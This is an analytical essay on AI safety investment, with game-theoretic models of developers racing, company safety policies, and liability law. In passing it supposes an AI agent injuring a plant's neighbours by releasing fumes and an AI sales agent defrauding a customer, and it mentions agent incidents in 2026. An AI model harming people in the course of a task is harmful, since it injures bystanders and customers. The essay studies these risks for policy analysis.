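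Companies also write few of these papers. The country figures in ETO's *AI safety* page imply a world total of about 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024. The ten most prolific companies contributed to fewer than 1,800 of them, or about 3 percent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten. In the narrow conference count, researchers could link only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 to a known safety organisation or funder. Across all years, 120 papers acknowledge the foundation Open Philanthropy. Much of the growth therefore came from universities, and it is weak evidence of what customers' money paid for.

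*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI research posts, 86 Anthropic research posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The samples are small, and a blog post may represent a week's work or a year's. The author suggests that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while its product teams began to publish more.

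### People who work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He based these numbers on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

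A doubling in three years is growth of about 26 percent a year. The author's fitted curve for technical staff gives 21 percent, partly because he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, which overstates staff numbers in the early years. But the 2022 estimate came from a less complete list, so some of the doubling comes from better counting. One commenter thought that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year.

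Only about 90 of the 600 worked for a frontier developer: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50. The company figures are probably too low. One reader put DeepMind's team at more than 40, and another calculated from past revisions that the whole count might be missing a third to a half of the field. The author also left out staff who work on safety only part of the time. Even if the true total for the four companies were three times as high, it would be fewer than 300.

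### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was the most specific public promise of safety investment any developer had made.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a fixed amount of computing capacity, while OpenAI's total capacity was roughly tripling every year. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that it had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity in use in 2023, the promised fifth would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. The company may also have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, in which case the promise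 was larger.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. That wording could cover filters and reliability training that customers would have paid for anyway.

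### Time for testing, and what developers report

A developer also invests in safety when it delays a release to make a model safer, because it gives up sales in the meantime. OpenAI said in March 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before release. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, which is plausible. The six months for GPT-4 also included retraining the model, so the periods aren't strictly comparable, and no one publishes testing times for several developers over time.

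The trend may have turned in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that some models crossed thresholds beyond which their own developers judged them too consequential to release without robust restrictions. It gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance.

Buyers still learn much more about what a model can do than about how safe it is. Stanford HAI listed which test results the developers of seven leading models had published. Nearly all reported scores on the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Most results were missing for tests of bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these tests. Stanford had pointed out the same gap in 2024 and 2025.

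Developers run safety tests internally, as Stanford acknowledges, but each chooses its own tests and few publish results in a comparable form. Customers therefore cannot easily reward the developer that does best. General openness has also declined since 2024. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose about their data, computing power and effects on society, rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

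### Grades and voluntary commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers looked at 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, Meta improved, four did worse and three stayed the same.

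The weakest area was existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade there was a D+, compared with a B+ for information sharing. The reviewers also criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as eroding the voluntary system before governments had a durable alternative in place.

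These grades measure practices and disclosure, so a company could spend a lot on safety without it showing in its grade. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. The summer edition also added indicators for serious incidents and military use, which may account for some of the lower grades. The decline is weak evidence that companies became less careful, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

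Studies of particular promises have found similar results. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was only a little above 50 percent. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

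That last result probably understates what companies do. A developer has strong commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing its model, and good reasons not to describe its defences in public. A missing safety policy is harder to excuse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral were among the companies that promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by early 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published a full one by June 2026.

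### What deployers pay for

The clearest evidence about demand comes from companies that deploy AI. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025 about which AI risks their organisations considered relevant and which they were actively reducing.

The share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, and the share working on cybersecurity rose from 53 to 61 percent. Over the same year, the share working on equity and fairness fell from 29 to 22 percent. Customer demand would produce roughly this pattern, because inaccurate answers and security breaches cost the deployer money, while unfair treatment mostly hurts other people. Only 12 percent considered national security risks relevant to them, and only 6 percent were working on them. For the risk of AI systems taking unintended actions on their own, 44 percent considered it relevant and 29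 percent were working on it.

Responsible AI budgets are modest. Of the companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41 percent expected to spend $25 million or more. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1 percent of revenue. Most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. These are the respondents' own estimates, and the survey did not cover China.

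Some of this money goes to outside firms that test AI systems or check them against a standard, a business known as AI assurance. In November 2024 the British government estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom sold these services, employed about 12,600 people and generated about £1 billion. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of the other firms' work is counted as assurance.

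Larger security companies have been buying startups that specialize in AI security. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. All three protected companies' AI systems from attack, a service those companies had an obvious reason to buy.

### Beside the growth in revenue

Developers usually report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Friar put OpenAI's at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, and the Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Anthropic reported about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's figure at more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

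| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6 billion (2024) | Over $40 billion (August 2026) | Self-reported for 2024, press report for 2026; unaudited |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | About $1 billion (start of 2025) | Over $65 billion (July 2026) | Self-reported, then one unnamed source; unaudited |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 370, or 4.2% (2024) | 999, or 8.3% (2026) | *How much of ML research is about AI safety*; 2026 incomplete |
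| Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | 1,278 (2024) | 1,521 (2025) | Stanford HAI; no figure for 2026 |
| Technical safety staff, all organisations | About 300 (2022) | About 600 (2025) | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*; outside estimate, no figure for 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing power for safety | 20% of 2023 stock promised | No figure | Self-reported promise; no published accounts |
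| Deployers reducing inaccuracy | 55% (2024) | 71% (2025) | Stanford HAI; self-reported |
| Deployers reducing unfairness | 29% (2024) | 22% (2025) | Stanford HAI; self-reported |
| Grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | C+, C+, C (winter 2025) | C+, C, C (summer 2026) | Future of Life Institute; partly self-reported |
| British AI assurance sector | About £1 billion (2024) | No figure | Government estimate |
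| Safety budgets of frontier developers | No figure | No figure | None published |

No measure of safety work in the table has grown as fast as revenue. OpenAI's sales rose more than sixfold in under two years, while the fastest-growing safety measure, the narrow count of conference papers, rose 2.7-fold. Safety staff grew by perhaps a quarter each year. Only the last row would settle whether safety spending has kept pace, because OpenAI or Anthropic could have increased its safety budget tenfold since 2024 without affecting any of these counts, particularly if the money went on computing power.

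### Two readings of the evidence

Someone who thinks investment follows demand can point to the deployer survey and the security acquisitions. Companies are spending more on accuracy and protection from attack, which their customers want, and giving less attention to unfairness, which hurts people who are not customers. The low grades for existential safety also fit this view, since customers don't complain to deployers about a loss of control that has not happened yet. On this reading, commercial growth will keep making AI more dependable but leave catastrophic risk to governments and foundations.

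Customer demand is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's weapons filters. Very few customers would pay extra for a chatbot that can't help a stranger make a pathogen, and the filters were expensive at first. Demand also doesn't explain why a company would withhold a model that many customers wanted to buy.

Alternatively, investment in catastrophic safety may be rising late, as the danger becomes concrete. Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made powerful language models widely familiar. OpenAI began to devote a larger share of its publications to safety as its models improved, and developers restricted models in 2026 after tests showed what the models could do. Developers also moved staff to security after that summer's incidents with AI agents, too late for the change to appear in the index. This is close to Shah's expectation in 2019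 that researchers would respond as the evidence came in.

Much of the new research came from universities, and the developers' grades mostly stayed flat or fell while their models became far more dangerous. Both facts weaken this account. Legal requirements may also explain some of the developers' apparent concern for safety. The Future of Life Institute observes that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

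On present evidence, demand explains deployers' spending on safety better than concern does, but neither explains developers' spending well. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how much money and computing power each developer has devoted to safety in every quarter since about 2023, broken down by the kind of harm the work was meant to prevent. An outside auditor would also need to have checked the definition of safety work. The most informative quarters would be those just after an alarming test result or an accident that harmed no customers. If demand drives investment, spending on preventing loss of control should barely change in those quarters. If concern drives it, spending should jump, even at developers that no new law covers, and stay high after the news coverage ends. Developers must already record which teams receive chips and staff, so much of the raw data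 probably exists, but none of them publishes it.

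## Competition between developers

*Race dynamics* means the pressure on each developer to spend less on safety because a less careful rival might otherwise get to market first. Developers can face this pressure even when all of them would prefer a slower, safer race, so it is a different problem from indifference to other people's safety.

### A two-company example

In a hypothetical race, two companies are close to finishing a very powerful AI model. Each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, which would earn it $100 billion. Either company can skip its last round of safety tests. Skipping them raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, at its rival's expense, and raises the chance of a disaster by 2 points. The disaster would cost each company $100 billion.

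Skipping the tests brings one company an expected gain of $10 billion (10 percent of the prize) and an expected loss of $2 billion (2 percent of the damage). If *V* is the prize and *L* is the company's own loss from a disaster, skipping the tests raises its expected profit when 0.10*V* > 0.02*L*, or *L* < 5*V*. The table gives a company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
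|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 | 38 |
| Company skips tests | 58 | 46 |

Skipping the tests earns a company $8 billion more whatever its rival does, so both skip them. Compared with both testing, each company still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 4 percentage points higher and each expects $4 billion less. Both would sign an agreement to test, but without enforcement each would gain by breaking it. If the disaster would cost everyone else $5 trillion, the added risk costs outsiders another $200 billion on average, which neither company takes into account.

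The example assumes the companies know the odds, choose once and cannot react to each other. It leaves out customers, who may avoid an untested product, and any value that staff place on other people's lives. It also assumes finishing first is worth a lot. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that competition in AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances. It adds that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market.

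Coming second has advantages too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that a later company can use the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can push companies to deploy too early, but can also make them wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's experiments. If skipping the tests raised a company's chance of winning by 1 percentage point instead of 10, skipping them would be worthwhile only when *L* was less than half of *V*.

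### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known mathematical model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the rivalry between today's AI companies. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

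A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because capability then has more effect on who wins and cutting precautions has less.

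Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
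| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model of a race to build AI, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety, since it would probably not have won anyway. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to give up safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the teams' enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival winning. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 percent.

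Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If skill matters far more than risk-taking (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster under full enmity is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages depend on the units in the model and are not forecasts. The teams choose once, cannot negotiate or stop, and face no customers or regulators. The most useful result for judging real companies is how the leader's safety varies with the size of its lead, because some companies have since written a similar condition into their policies.

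### When companies can cooperate

In many industries, such as pharmaceuticals, companies profit from being early but do not compete by making their products ever more dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that competition can't push drug safety below a certain level, because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. In AI, competition can push safety much lower.

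Where it is too low, the companies have to cooperate. They are more likely to do so if they trust each other. In the two-company example, cooperation also becomes easier if testing together pays more than $50 billion, if a company that tests alone gets more than $38 billion, if one that skips the tests alone gets less than $58 billion, or if skipping them together leaves each company with less than $46 billion. Joint safety research and outside oversight could bring about such changes. The companies could also agree on a minimum of testing and still compete on everything else.

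Companies that care about more than profit would find this easier. The paper treats them as pure profit-seekers to study a bad case, and warns that doing so may encourage them to act that way.

### Shah's reply

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah doubted that developers would race recklessly towards a catastrophe that would kill them too. He considered an extreme case in which the United States and China both believe that the first to reach AGI wins everything. He said this might worry him a bit, but he still did not expect either side to race ahead with no thought for safety, because extinction would be worse than losing.

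Shah's view holds in the two-company example if a developer's own loss is large enough. If *L* is $600 billion instead of $100 billion, skipping the tests costs a company $12 billion and gains it $10 billion, so each company runs the tests regardless of what its rival does. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, Shah's view corresponds to a low value of *e*. If losing the race is only a twentieth as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster with five teams and public capabilities falls from 83 to 12 percent (with μ = 1). It doesn't fall to zero, because a leader with a rival very close behind will still take some risk.

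Caution also requires the companies to agree about the danger. If one company believes that skipping the tests adds half a point to the chance of disaster instead of 2 points, it will skip them as long as its own loss from a disaster is less than 20 times the prize. The least worried company is therefore the most likely to skip its tests, and it may be wrong about the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that the company's critics are wrong to imagine an industry in which everyone wants to go slower. He thinks some ways of reducing AI risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. This is a serious argument for staying in the race, although several companies can each believe it applies to them.

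A company with a secure lead has less reason to take risks than one that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified game, so it shows how people respond to such incentives but not how a company's board would act.

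Shah's argument is weaker for a disaster that kills thousands of strangers or shuts down a power grid, because the developer would bear only part of the loss. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so in the two-company example it would skip the tests for any prize above $100 billion.

### Two companies that can watch each other

Companies in a real race can change speed when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when this would lead two profit-seeking companies to slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can develop at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, and safety knowledge improves at a constant rate below that maximum. Once the more capable company's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. This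 risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with *pacing*. In pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety knowledge waits for that knowledge to reach its level and then advances at the same speed, while the other company catches up. A company's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and falls at rate β (beta) with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. They summarise the danger of racing as the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has in the model.

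- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and permanent pacing from a tie is not an equilibrium.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.
- Between these two values, both are equilibria.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the companies start level with each other and with safety knowledge, each would get a total payoff of 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured against its initial rate of profit, so pacing is worth 16 percent more to both. But if one company has a small lead and its rival is determined to race, the leader would get 0.340 by slowing down until the rival caught up and 0.345 by racing from the start. Each company will therefore race if it expects the other to, even though both would prefer to pace.

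This supports Shah when the risk is high and the companies know it. At intermediate risk, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint can also fail when safety research has fallen far behind, because the leader would have to wait too long for it to catch up. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advanced at nine tenths of the maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing would sacrifice little growth.

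Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the intermediate range, with an upper limit on the risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded the opposite about information because the teams in their model choose only once. A leader that knows a rival is close then mainly learns how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. When companies can react to each other, the same knowledge lets them detect cheating and respond. Public test scores may therefore encourage racing among companies with no agreement, but companies with an agreement would need something like those scores to enforce it.

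### How much slower a common rule would be

Economists disagree about how much rivalry speeds up AI development, and they have no controlled comparison of real companies to go by. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect for a hypothetical period of very rapid progress that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

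In Gan's model, three companies, called labs, each devote a constant share of their computing power to making AI models more capable, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead gives it 2.5 times the odds of a given rival.

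The table gives the main results. A *common rule* sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
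| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the difference comes from how labs judge one more month of delay. For a racing lab, a month's delay lowers the expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 percent is because later money is worth less and 2.5 percent is because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut the cumulative hazard by more than 8.25 percentage points (three times 2.75). Cumulative hazard is the sum *H* of the risks over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Under a common rule, delay doesn't lower any lab's chance of winning, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough to justify a month's delay.

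One careful lab achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. If one lab alone adopts the research share that the rule would require, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve, though it would still be a very large improvement.

These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of commercial competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12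 percent, no positive reward for speed can reproduce the assumed race. In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a period of such rapid progress.

The labs' payoff also excludes what customers pay and what the public gains from better models, so an almost complete halt to research for several years looks less harmful than it would be.

Gan's model seems to disagree with Fudenberg and Koh's about high risk. Gan's labs race towards a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high enough risk rules out permanent racing. One reason is that Gan's labs fix their research shares at the start and cannot reward or punish each other later. Another is that the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most capable company, so a leader that slows down can remove all of it until its rival catches up. Real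 developers can react to each other, but there are more than two of them and each can cause an accident.

### Racing when winning is a bad bet

A company may race to build AGI even if it expects the result to be harmful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

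A company may race to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by winning. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI will cause a catastrophe with 40 percent probability whichever of two companies builds it. Success is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a catastrophe costs each company $300 billion. The winner then expects to lose $60 billion. But a company that stays out still bears the risk from its rival's AGI and expects to lose $120 billion. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose $90 billion, so it joins.

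The critical number also determines how extra money affects safety. More resources for each company can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the money on safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many. AGI arrives sooner in both cases. A limit on computing chips could therefore affect safety differently depending on the number of companies. These results show the direction of the effects but don't estimate how many companies would be too many in reality.

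Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one company's restraint. They find that if a company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all may benefit. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. Both models depend on a credible commitment, but a company can usually rewrite its own policy.

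### How company policies treat rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

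Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead, much as the winner's caution depends on its lead in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a reasonable defence of this change. In the model, the danger comes only from the most capable company, so a pause by a company that is behind does not directly reduce it. But a pause that requires a significant lead is least likely in a close race, when the pressure to cut safety is greatest.

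In April 2025, OpenAI had included a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

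A clause that lets a developer cut its safeguards if a rival does may help keep rivals careful, since a company that cuts its safeguards first can expect others to follow and cancel its advantage. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat to race can sustain pacing if the companies value pacing more than a race. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest, and the threat won't deter a rival that welcomes a race.

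### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, after incidents involving AI agents, both companies had paused some of their training. On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

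Other leaders reacted quickly. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

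Critics saw self-interest in the companies' calls. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This is plausible, because a rule that slows everyone also makes it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leaders. In the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita offers a different explanation, that companies may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company might have both motives. The details of a rule would be better evidence of motive than the companies' speeches. Expensive licences for every new entrant would support the critics, while limits on only the largest developers would be hard to explain as protection for those developers.

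Companies' voluntary promises have covered evaluation but not the speed of development. Evaluators can find dangers and may cause a delay, but a company can accept evaluation and still develop its next model as fast as before.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan, who in November still called it the industry's latest response, explains that each company agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

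In Gan's model, even much more safety work would not end the race. If every lab used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited research. The exact response is unrealistic because it leaves no computing power for customers, but it illustrates how companies can respond to a safety improvement by speeding up their research.

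An agreement on speed would also raise a legal problem, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites an October warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that this might raise antitrust concerns. American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. Companies might therefore find a common safety standard easier to justify than an agreement on prices, but a joint limit on research would be harder to classify.

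Each company would also need to know whether the others were keeping to the limit. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so one could still get ahead with a model its rivals had not seen.

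## Liability, insurance and private auditors

A developer racing its competitors has little financial reason to consider the harm its model could do to strangers. Tort law can give it one by letting injured people sue the developer for compensation, even if they never bought the model.

### From an injury to next year's budget

Suppose an AI agent controlling the ventilation in a chemical plant releases fumes that injure the neighbours, who sue the developer of the underlying model for $10 million. They must show a legally recognised injury and prove that the model helped cause it. Under *negligence*, they must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they don't have to, because the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If they win, the developer learns what such an accident costs. If it expects one every year, it will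 save money by spending $3 million on tests that prevent it.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Stricter rules for defective goods would apply if software counted as a product, but no state court has clearly decided whether it does. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would apply such rules to AI nationwide.

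The neighbours have a stronger case because their injury is physical. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks nobody would be liable under existing law if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauded a customer. He wants courts to give developers a duty to take care that their agents do not do anything that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

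Tracing the cause of harm is harder with AI than with a faulty brake, because several companies and a plant worker may each have contributed, and the defendants hold most of the records. But a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

Proving carelessness is expensive. Nobody can open a model and point to the broken part, so the neighbours would need experts to explain what a careful developer would have tested. Ramakrishnan expects people injured by outrageous chatbot behaviour could usually find enough evidence, but the expense reduces what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing. He proposes that a clear malfunction alone should be enough to bring the case before a jury.

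Damages may also fail to make the next model safer. A developer that studies a danger and releases the model anyway creates written evidence for future plaintiffs, while one that never investigated has few records to disclose. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds disturbing because the public relies on developers to discover them. Courts can treat a failure to test as negligence, but plaintiffs would first have to identify the test that the developer should have run.

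### Harm larger than the company

Any large developer could pay the neighbours their $10 million. A company is *judgment-proof* when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, so a court cannot make it pay in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 in liability like one that brings $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

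A hypothetical AI company is worth $50 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1,000 billion in harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance. The table compares society's position with the company's, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss with the precaution | 5 | 0.25 |
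| Saving | 5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of the precaution | 2 | 2 |
| Net result | 3 better off | 1.75 worse off |

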